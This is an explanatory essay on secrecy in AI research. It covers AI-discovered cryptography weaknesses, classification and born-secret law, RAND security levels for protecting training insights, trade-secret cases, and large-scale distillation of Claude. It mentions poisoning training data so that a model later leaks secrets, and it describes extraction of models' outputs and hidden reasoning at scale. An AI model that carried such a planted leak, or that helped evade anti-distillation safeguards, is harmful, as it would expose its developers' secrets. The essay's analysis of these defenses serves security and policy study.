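On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. They had told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

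A few days earlier, Anthropic had handled a different discovery more openly. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) reports that Anthropic shared findings on lattice cryptography privately in November. On November 30 it published them in papers. Lattice cryptography is the basis of some of the new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack described in the papers would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists, so criminals could not use it.

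When security researchers find a dangerous flaw, they usually tell the people who can fix it first and publish the details later. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) explains that the delay gives defenders time to make repairs, that publication then informs everyone else affected, and that hiding a flaw does not remove the danger, since someone else may find it. The companies followed the first half of this practice, but replacing the cryptography will take much longer than fixing an ordinary bug. They did not say whether they would ever publish the rest.

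The secret seems to have lasted several months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the government had been discussing the problem since the summer, and that Google had also reported progress, though less. By this account, the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Very few organizations had models this good, and they went to the government early, much as the physicists had gone to Breit.

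But they could not stay silent, because nobody would hurry to replace the old cryptography without a reason. On December 2 the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive American networks to replace it faster, citing private disclosures from AI companies. It gave so little detail that people speculated. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes rumors that banks and large parts of the internet might be days or weeks from disaster. Cryptocurrency prices plunged. In *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), a US official reassures readers that they don't need to hoard food.

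The warnings also helped anyone who wanted to find the weaknesses. A rival could learn from the companies' statement that AI models had found flaws in the mathematics of cryptography now in use, and that the new standards, which rest on different mathematics, did not share them. Those two facts greatly narrow the search. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) reports that by December 7 *The New York Times* had identified elliptic-curve cryptography, a common method for agreeing on keys and signing messages, as an area of concern. The news that two groups had succeeded may help a rival more than the name of the method, as OpenAI's own response to the Navier–Stokes rumor suggests.

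Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, defends caution about disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside a few laboratories or one country. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the evidence supports her argument, since two companies made these discoveries separately within a short time. The companies make a similar point in their statement, writing that "American labs are not the only research labs."

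Officials and companies have therefore also considered limiting who can do such research. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the laboratories to pause the research, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). By December 8 Anthropic had barred customers from using Claude to find new ways to break widely used cryptography. The company acknowledged that its safeguards might also block some legitimate work, including the design of new cryptography.

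Grubbs, an academic cryptographer, fears that such limits will stifle independent research, which the NSA failed to do after 1977. He also thinks they will hinder the engineers who have to replace the weak systems. His second objection is more urgent, because the secrecy is useful only if those engineers finish before someone else finds the flaws. Silence was possible in 1940 because few people could do the research. Restrictions on Claude might reduce the number of people who can look for the flaws, but they do not apply to a model that someone has downloaded. In early December the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best public ones. The unreleased models that found the weaknesses are probably further ahead, but even Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish replacing the cryptography in their own systems until the first half of 2027.

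## Classification: making knowledge secret by law

Under classification, the government declares certain information secret, and anyone who reveals it can lose their job or go to prison. By contrast, neither Breit's committee nor the NSA's reviewers could punish an author who published anyway. In the United States, an executive order governs most secrets, while the Atomic Energy Act sets stricter rules for nuclear ones.

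### How information becomes classified

Most American secrets start with an official whom the president or an agency head has authorized to classify information. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, the official must decide that the information concerns a listed subject, such as military plans or intelligence methods, and that releasing it could damage national security. The official then classifies it as Confidential if its release could cause damage, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. Markings on the document show the level, who chose it and when the secrecy should end.

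Most classified documents inherit their secrecy from earlier ones. An analyst who paraphrases a Secret report in a new memo must mark those paragraphs Secret and copy the report's declassification date, but needs no special authority to do so. Many programs also have a classification guide, which lists which kinds of facts are secret and at what level, so a researcher can mark a new result without asking anyone.

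A person may read a classified document only with both a clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation, and a need to know that particular information. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who spent the summer of 1957 at Los Alamos, recalls in *Secrets* that the FBI contacted his friends and neighbors before he received the Q clearance that the laboratory's technical staff needed. After a couple of days there, he and his office mate realized that nobody was going to tell them anything, including what they were supposed to work on, so they chose their own physics problem.

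Agencies deal with most leaks themselves, for example by revoking the leaker's clearance. The government can also prosecute under the Espionage Act, which allows up to ten years in prison for each offense. But *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that a trial may force the government to confirm or reveal more secrets. Prosecutors sometimes go ahead anyway. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman who shared Top Secret documents in a Discord chat group, received a 15-year sentence in 2024.

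Classification normally ends on the date marked on the document. Records of permanent historical value are declassified automatically after 25 years unless an agency obtains an exemption, and anyone can ask for an earlier review.

The executive order covers only information that the government owns, controls or pays someone to produce, so officials cannot use it to classify what a private company discovers with its own money. It also excludes basic research that has no clear connection to national security.

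### Restricted Data

Nuclear information has no such protection. In 1946, when many politicians hoped that secrecy would preserve the American monopoly on the bomb, Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act. The act created the category of Restricted Data, which included "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing nuclear material, or using that material to generate power.

*Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021), a review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, explains that earlier government secrets had been temporary. The Atomic Energy Act instead covered a whole subject, no matter who produced the information or where. Anyone who passed it on to injure the United States or help another country could face life in prison or execution. The information the act covers, known as Restricted Data, is called "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, without any official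 having to classify it. It stays secret until the government removes it from the category.

Congress passed a second act in 1954 so that private companies could build nuclear power plants. The new law let the government share Restricted Data with industry and release information that posed no "undue risk" to national security. But it kept the principle that nuclear information is born secret, and added weapon design to the definition of Restricted Data.

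The rule can therefore apply to an idea that a private person reaches alone. In 1969 the physicist Keith Brueckner, who was working with a private company, applied for three patents on using lasers to produce fusion power. The government told him that his ideas were classified because scientists in the hydrogen bomb program had already had them. According to Jeremy Bernstein, Brueckner could argue that his invention was independent, and perhaps even the first, because the earlier work was secret. He filed a dozen more applications, and the two sides eventually compromised. The young physicists in Livermore's Nth Country Experiment likewise needed clearances, although they used only public sources, because any weapon design they worked out would be secret as soon as they wrote it down.

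Officials have trouble enforcing this rule on the public, because trying to suppress a text suggests that it is accurate. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear program after the war, eventually settled on "no comment" as its usual answer to popular books and articles about the bomb. But in 1950 it made *Scientific American* destroy several thousand copies of an issue with an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at wartime Los Alamos. Jeremy Bernstein, who knew Bethe, says nobody was more careful with Restricted Data, but the commission thought that an article on the subject by someone so eminent was itself revealing.

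The government has waited to see whether some research is dangerous before classifying it. Under Department of Energy procedures, scientists could work openly on most new ways of separating uranium isotopes until a method showed a reasonable chance of producing practical quantities. The classification specialist Arvin Quist described such information as classified at "adolescence" rather than at birth. A similar rule for AI might leave small experiments unrestricted and restrict a technique only once it worked on a large model.

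### Secrecy orders and export rules

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers inventions of every kind, but only when someone applies for a patent. The Patent Office screens applications and sends sensitive ones to defense agencies. If the head of an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). While the order lasts, the office does not publish the application or grant the patent. Agencies normally have to renew an order every year, but some last for decades. An application for a cipher machine, filed in 1936, did not become a patent until 2000.

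The Federation of American Scientists, which tracks government secrecy, notes in *Invention Secrecy* that a secrecy order can apply to an invention that a private person owns and developed without government support. Some orders only restrict exports, while others forbid all disclosure. Inventors can seek compensation, but it may be small. Two inventors who sued the Air Force settled for $63,000 in 2015.

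At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to Patent Office figures in FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The office had issued 356 new orders in the previous twelve months, compared with 45 in fiscal 2020. An updated web page, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), puts the total for 2025 at 6,543. The page is a weaker source, but its total matches the official 2024 figure plus the 102 new orders and minus the 30 withdrawals it reports.

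Few recent secrecy orders have applied to private inventors rather than government employees and contractors. Private inventors received 43 of the 85 new orders in 2018, but none of the 356 in fiscal 2024. FAS considers orders against private inventors constitutionally suspect because they stop citizens from speaking. AI developers could easily avoid secrecy orders by not applying for patents on their training methods, which many prefer to keep as trade secrets anyway.

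Export law can restrict conversations as well as shipments. If an engineer in California explains a controlled technology to a colleague who is a foreign citizen, the law may treat this as an export to the colleague's country and require a license. This restriction doesn't apply to permanent residents, published information or most fundamental research. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed AI models. In May, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would withdraw the rule.

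Until 1996 the arms export rules that Joseph Meyer had invoked against cryptographers in 1977 treated most encryption software as a munition. In 1994 the State Department decided that a book of printed encryption programs could be exported freely, but not a disk containing the same programs. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program, and in 1996 a federal court agreed that its source code was speech. At the end of that year President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the ordinary export list, and officials relaxed the rules much further in 2000. Mark and Scher point out that Bernstein's case set no binding precedent and ended before it could reach the Supreme Court.

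### The *Progressive* case

Only one court has directly considered whether the government can stop a private citizen from publishing information that is born secret. In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with little scientific training and no security clearance, wanted to show that nuclear secrecy prevented public debate without protecting anyone. He spent months reading public sources and interviewing people, including some who worked in the weapons industry, and wrote "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It" for *The Progressive*, a small magazine in Madison, Wisconsin.

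The Department of Energy saw a draft, said it contained Restricted Data, and offered to rewrite it. The editors refused, and in March the government asked a federal court to stop publication. Lawyers call such an order a prior restraint, and American courts almost never allow one. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under a standard from that case, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

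Judge Robert Warren decided that the hydrogen bomb met this standard and ordered the magazine not to publish. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop the weapon faster. He wrote that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would infringe its right to free speech, but a mistaken ruling in its favor "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Much of the evidence was secret. The magazine's lawyers obtained security clearances, but the editors would not apply and so could not read the whole case against them.

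The lawsuit encouraged others to look for the secret. A researcher helping the defense found sensitive weapons reports on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, because officials had declassified them by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, described what he had worked out about the bomb in a long letter to a senator and sent copies to several newspapers. The Department of Energy declared the letter secret too, but on September 16 another Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed it. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

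The court had delayed the article by about six months. But by suing to block it, the government had also revealed to people in foreign weapons programs that Morland was at least close to the truth, which readers could not otherwise have known.

The government withdrew after an appeals court had heard arguments but before it ruled, so the constitutional question is still open. Many lawyers expected the Supreme Court to reject the born-secret rule if it heard the case, and the government avoided that risk by withdrawing. Judge Warren's decision does not bind other courts.

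### What secrecy costs the people who keep it

In 2015 American officials made 53,425 new decisions to classify information, according to Shapin. For each new decision, employees and contractors marked nearly a thousand documents, 52.8 million in all, because they contained material that was already secret. Those numbers have since fallen, but the system cost almost $17 billion in 2016.

Much of this secrecy is probably unnecessary. Thomas Kean, who led the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001, said that three-quarters of the classified material he read should not have been secret. In 2004 a senior Pentagon official told Congress that perhaps half of all classified information was overclassified. These figures are experienced readers' impressions rather than careful counts, but they are plausible because officials rarely get into trouble for classifying too much and may lose their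 careers for letting a real secret out.

Secrecy can also keep scientists from learning from each other. In 1957 Jeremy Bernstein needed his security clearance to attend a seminar on fusion power. A little more than a year later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union presented their fusion research openly at a conference in Geneva. Bernstein writes that the Russians had more to teach the Americans than to learn from them. The economist Daniel Gross studied the thousands of patent secrecy orders from the Second World War and found a similar effect. The orders seem to have kept sensitive inventions out of public view, but they also reduced the number of later inventions that built on them.

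Compartmentalization can slow the secret work itself. General Groves made it a rule throughout the Manhattan Project, and Wellerstein guesses that before Hiroshima about 1 percent of the project's employees knew they were working on an atomic weapon. Groves believed the rule also kept scientists from getting distracted by other people's problems. But Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told him that scientists had to talk across their specialties to make technical progress. Groves gave way at Los Alamos, where scientists with white badges could attend a weekly colloquium on the laboratory's problems. Technicians and secretaries with red badges could learn a great deal about their own work but nothing beyond it.

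Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at the laboratory, described how a group of Army technicians worked faster after managers relaxed the rule for them. The technicians operated calculating machines without knowing what their numbers were for, and solved three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got permission for Feynman to tell them about the project. They began working at night and inventing better methods, and solved nine problems in the next three months. Feynman told the story decades later, and practice must have accounted for some of the improvement. Still, people who know the purpose of their work can notice mistakes and suggest shortcuts, which the technicians could hardly have done before.

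Oppenheimer's openness probably also helped Fuchs understand the whole bomb. Nobody has measured whether the time it saved the Americans outweighed the help it gave the Soviet Union.

Defenders of secrecy can accept most of these drawbacks and reply that secrecy only has to delay a rival. After the first Soviet test in 1949, Shapin writes, American officials could no longer hope to protect the basic secret of the bomb and began using secrecy to keep their lead in building better bombs. By that standard, secrecy is worthwhile if it slows the rival more than it slows the program. If compartmentalization delays a program by six months but denies a rival information that would save it two years, the program's lead grows by eighteen months.

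The argument is sound but incomplete, because a lead is useful only if someone uses it. If compartmentalization also slowed a licensed AI laboratory's safety research, the laboratory would use up some of the time that secrecy gained.

### Could the government classify AI research?

A government that ran or paid for a licensed laboratory could classify the laboratory's findings under the existing executive order. It would need a born-secret rule only to silence outsiders who reached the same results independently, because the laboratory's staff would hold clearances and sign secrecy agreements. MIRI's draft treaty borrows the born-secret idea for some AI research.

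Mark and Scher conclude that no American agency now has the power to classify private AI research, and that Congress would have to grant it in clear terms. They consider classification a sound policy, which makes their doubts about whether it would survive in court more credible. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train AI, because engineers write and discuss them like other texts. Model weights probably have less protection, because they are machine instructions that humans cannot read. A government might therefore find it easier to restrict the release of a finished model than to stop a researcher from explaining how to build one.

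To stop publication, officials would also have to meet the standard from the Pentagon Papers case. In 1979 they could point to hydrogen bombs that had already exploded, but Mark and Scher think a court might dismiss the danger from superintelligence as speculative. The government would probably have a stronger case for blocking a narrow finding, such as a practical way to break cryptography that banks still use, because it could tell a judge exactly who would be harmed and how soon.

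The practical differences are at least as serious. In 1946 the US government controlled nearly all the important knowledge in the country about how to build atomic bombs. Most of what is known about building advanced AI was developed by private companies, often from published research. Many of their researchers are foreign citizens who could not easily obtain American clearances. Classification could cover future discoveries, but these researchers would still have the knowledge they already hold.

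American law also has little power over discoveries made abroad. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer whom the Soviet Union captured at the end of the Second World War, knew nothing about uranium centrifuges when his captors told him to design one. According to Jeremy Bernstein, Zippe's machine was far more efficient than the one an American physicist had built during the war. The Soviet Union released Zippe in 1956, and he took his knowledge to the centrifuge industry in the West.

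In December 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen said that Biden administration officials had told him they could classify the mathematics behind AI, as earlier governments had classified areas of physics. No classification order followed, and the Trump administration appears not to have publicly proposed one.

The Trump administration has instead kept its own oversight of AI secret. Semafor reports that the administration asked the leading companies to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release, under a framework it did not plan to publish. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal (*SCOOP*, 2026) that there may be good reasons to classify the test questions, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". His distinction is sensible, because companies that had seen the questions could train their models to pass, whereas they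 need to know the program's rules to follow them. The framework was still unpublished by mid-October. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

The NSA seems to have gone further in private. VandeHei reports that it sometimes slows the release of new models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". The disputed request to pause cryptography work would also have been private. The companies are responsible for their own security, and VandeHei writes that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the cryptography research from them.

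## How research ideas leave AI companies, and what it would take to stop them

If Mark and Scher are right that no American agency can classify private AI research, AI companies have to guard their methods themselves. A July 2026 RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sets out to describe what that would take. It defines an algorithmic insight as new know-how about designing a model, training it, refining it after training or running it efficiently. The definition excludes model weights, raw data and anything already public.

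### Why an idea is harder to guard than a model

Small insights are the hardest to protect. A researcher can explain a new way of phrasing instructions to a model in a few sentences, while a complete training system may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Insights are also harder to protect when more people need them. A small team can keep a secret, but a company usually has to tell many engineers about a training technique before it can use it. The difficulty also depends on the form an insight takes and how visible it is in the finished model.

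Unfortunately for the companies, an insight can be both small and extremely valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how much an insight is worth and how easy it is to defend. One of their examples is the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, which someone could have given away in an overheard phone call. (Nobody had to steal it, because Google researchers published it in 2017.)

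Weights are easier to protect than ideas because a company can keep them in one place. An earlier RAND study set out five levels of security for weights, and from the second level up the company stores them only on servers, never on laptops, which rules out a class of attacks on employees' computers. A company can't do the same with an idea its researchers are still developing, because they have to write code, read each other's results and argue about them. The size of the weights also protects them from slow methods of theft, such as photographing a screen through a window, whereas a photograph of a whiteboard might be enough to steal an idea.

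Anyone who wants to protect the ideas has to protect the weights too, since an expert who obtains the weights can work out some of the methods behind them.

### What worried the experts

The RAND team consulted 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, the other ten answered in writing, and the team interviewed eight experts in more depth. The experts judged which kinds of attack would be feasible for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable governments.

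The resulting list has 44 routes by which an insight could leave a company. Thirty-eight come from the earlier study of weights. The team added six because people can remember ideas, talk about them and leave them in view. The six are former employees, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, getting an employee to reveal something in a seemingly innocent conversation, and tampering with a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets.

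The experts worried most about leaks through people. AI researchers are used to discussing their work at conferences and over dinner, and they may not know which details their employer considers secret. A friendly stranger who asks good questions can therefore learn a lot from a researcher who doesn't intend to reveal anything.

Even an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 could use some of the routes. These included passwords that employees had left exposed, badly configured systems, staff who could be tricked into giving access, weaknesses in outside software, and former employees. Such attacks require little skill because they rely mainly on the company's mistakes.

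These rankings reflect the experts' judgment, since nobody has a reliable count of thefts from AI companies. Most of the experts were security specialists, and only one was an expert in AI research, so the group was probably better at judging how attackers get in than how much a precaution would slow research. But their concern about people fits the Manhattan Project, whose most damaging spies worked inside it.

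### Five levels of protection

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it and the corresponding protection for model weights.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and $1,000 | Monitoring of important computers | Very little |
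| 2 | A skilled hacker with several weeks and $10,000 | Encrypted devices, sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff | Little |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behavior, no personal devices for research | Noticeable limits on flexibility |
| 4 | A leading intelligence agency using 100 people for a year and $10 million | Networks cut off from the internet, two-person access to the most sensitive insights, travel rules | The organization works in a fundamentally different way |
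| 5 | A government's top-priority operation, with 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion | Isolated and hardened buildings, security clearances, no remote work | Security comes first even when systems are down |

The first two levels are ordinary good practice, and many AI companies probably meet them already. At the third level, a company has to label its documents by sensitivity, divide its research into compartments with separate access lists, and watch for employees who behave unusually. Defense contractors work under similar rules.

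At the fourth level, researchers would have to report personal relationships and let the company review their publications. They would also have to take vacations, so that colleagues covering for them might notice anything irregular. Managers would plant false information to trace leaks. Researchers could no longer use AI coding assistants that run on another company's servers.

At the fifth level, staff might have to live on site, and nobody could belong to more than one of the most secret compartments. The limit on compartments would be particularly hard to follow in AI, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. General Groves relaxed compartmentalization at Los Alamos for much the same reason.

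Even the fifth level does not guarantee security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable governments. Los Alamos housed its staff on site and read their mail, but the design of the bomb still leaked.

The experts agreed about the lower levels and the need for compartments, but not about how far to go. Several with a background in cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against stray electronic signals were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential against a foreign government. Experts who wanted strong security and those who stressed the lost productivity agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would greatly reduce productivity, but they disagreed about whether the secrets were valuable enough to justify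 the disruption.

A licensed laboratory would weigh these drawbacks differently from a company. A company that slows its research by six months may lose its lead to a competitor, while a laboratory with a legal monopoly has no lawful competitor. The laboratory might still have to worry about a secret program abroad, and delays would hold up its safety research too. Governments could also supply the background checks and secure buildings that companies would struggle to provide themselves. But these preparations can take years, so a laboratory set up in a hurry would probably begin work before its security was ready.

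### An engineer who copied files

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing confidential files three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. The files described the chips and software that Google's data centers use to train large AI models. A federal grand jury first indicted him in March 2024.

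In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had taken thousands of pages, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports that in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge, who saw no sign "that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government".

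The theft convictions stood, and each carried a maximum of ten years in prison. Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that he must also pay a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution.

A sentence this short may not deter someone whom a competitor has offered a fortune. Jack Teixeira got fifteen years for sharing classified documents, so classifying a licensed laboratory's work might make theft much riskier. But even a harsh sentence comes late. More than four years passed between the first thefts and Ding's sentencing, long enough for many AI techniques to go out of date. Prosecutors also had copied files to show the jury, and would have had a much harder case against an engineer who only remembered how Google's system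 worked.

### Researchers who change jobs

Researchers often move between AI companies, and most of this movement is legal. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Elon Musk's company xAI started in 2023 with researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, and in 2025 Meta recruited heavily from its competitors for a new laboratory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that people who leave may not realize that something they know is a trade secret, and may think of it as part of their experience.

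California, where many AI companies are based, does little to stop employees from moving to competitors. Its law makes most non-compete clauses unenforceable. Some other states let an employer keep a former employee out of a similar job on the theory, called "inevitable disclosure", that the person could hardly avoid using the old employer's secrets there. California does not recognize this theory, according to OpenAI's lawyers, Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025).

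xAI sued OpenAI over trade secrets in September 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), xAI pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time and said that two of them had moved its source code onto their own devices. Judge Rita Lin wrote that nothing indicated that OpenAI "told or encouraged them to do so", as quoted in Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*. She dismissed the suit in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend its complaint.

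xAI's second attempt concentrated on a job interview. One of the two, an engineer named Li, had worked on the training of xAI's Grok 4 model and gave OpenAI a presentation about his work while he was still at xAI. The company alleged that his slides covered its training recipes, the problems it had run into and which methods had worked best. An experienced engineer could convey much of that from memory.

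In June Judge Lin dismissed the case without letting xAI amend its complaint again. Her *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, shows how hard it is to hold a competitor responsible. Employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, she wrote, and if that counted as encouraging theft, they could be sued every time they asked. xAI also had to show that OpenAI's engineers knew or should have known that they were hearing trade secrets. The first slide had the word "confidential" on it, but xAI did not claim that Li had displayed the slides. Even if he had, the interviewers might have thought the word referred to his own agreement to keep the recruitment secret.

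She added that OpenAI would not have broken federal trade-secret law merely by listening, because a company breaks that law only if it actively acquires a secret, uses it or discloses it.

The court considered only whether xAI's complaint was strong enough to proceed, so nobody has established what Li told OpenAI. In a separate case, he invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself when asked whether he had shared xAI's secrets with OpenAI. If its case against OpenAI had gone further, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used the secrets. A trade-secret lawyer discusses this problem in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. As in the Navier–Stokes dispute, a finished product may give little sign of where its makers got their ideas.

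A general prohibition would make some of this easier. If only one laboratory in the world could legally do frontier research, a researcher who left it would have no lawful competitor to join. Regulators could also shut down an illegal training run without proving where its methods came from. But former staff could still work for a government outside the agreement, or for a company that builds permitted narrow systems and would want their advice. Hausenloy and colleagues would forbid staff to take similar jobs, a ban that would probably require new legislation in California. The laboratory might also have to pay former staff for years, as the United States paid Soviet weapons scientists, because they would still need an income if they could not legally use their skills elsewhere.

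### Learning from a model's answers

If a company lets the public use its model, competitors can also distill it, that is, train a "student" model on its answers. They can have the "teacher" model grade the student's attempts too, and use the grades as rewards in further training. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but distilling someone else's model without permission is controversial.

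In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Yusuf Mahmood told a congressional committee in April that OpenAI had sent it a memo in February with similar accusations against DeepSeek and others.

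Lawfare describes a letter in which Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports the larger figures below, which Anthropic published in September. These figures cover periods of different lengths, so the last column gives a rough daily average.

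| Developer | Exchanges Anthropic attributed to it | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

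The US government has made the same accusation. On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory about "industrial-scale distillation campaigns". They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had been extracting material from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). At the end of the month OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

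China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims groundless. The ministry's spokesperson, quoted in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported on Anthropic's letter in June. Both articles appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

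The Chinese complaint about double standards has some basis. Musk admitted in court that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. In July Beijing accused American companies of training on Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). The American accusations may still be true, but this suggests that developers in both countries find distillation useful.

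Anthropic can count the questions sent to its model, but it is much harder to tell how useful the answers were. Only the Chinese developers know what they did with the answers and how much their own research contributed. Anthropic also competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips, so it has reasons to emphasize the danger.

Outside experts disagree about the role of distillation in the rapid progress of Chinese models. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, told reporters that theft through distillation was "part of the reason" for that progress, in remarks quoted by Just Security. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, July 2026) reports that when US officials accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model this way, other researchers replied that there was no evidence for it, and some pointed to the model's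 technical innovations. The accusations that Anthropic and OpenAI made later, in September, make it more likely that Moonshot used distillation, but they don't show how much of K3's ability came from it.

In 2023, the founder of ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, reportedly forbade its researchers to distill competitors' models and accepted that progress would be slower (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). If the report is right, he thought distillation would save time but the company could manage without it.

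Distilled models may also be weaker than they look. According to a summary by ASIS International, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April memo that they appear to match the originals on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also argued their abilities may not last. Kratsios had a political reason to belittle Chinese models, but his argument fits the finding that open models, many of them Chinese, lag further behind on private tests than on public ones. That gap could also have other causes, such as training on the public tests.

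A student model learns from a teacher model's answers, which do not show how the teacher's developers trained it. The student's developer may therefore have to collect new answers whenever a better teacher appears. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company that had stolen the training method could have improved its next model without collecting more answers.

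Defenses can reduce distillation without ending it. In October Anthropic reported early results suggesting that new safeguards cut the data distillers obtained by 90 to 99 percent. Even one percent of the exchanges it attributed to Alibaba would be about 1.5 million, far more than a capable student model may need. Companies have also struggled to protect their models' hidden reasoning, though Anthropic says the October safeguards greatly reduced how much of it people could extract.

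### Models that learn how their makers work

An AI company can also leak its methods through a model even if no one copies the weights or trains another model on its outputs. Suppose the company trains a model on its internal work to help its researchers. An outsider who later uses the same model might describe a training run that keeps failing and ask for help. The model's answer could include a solution that the company has never published. The outsider might not know that the solution was secret, and the company might never notice the leak.

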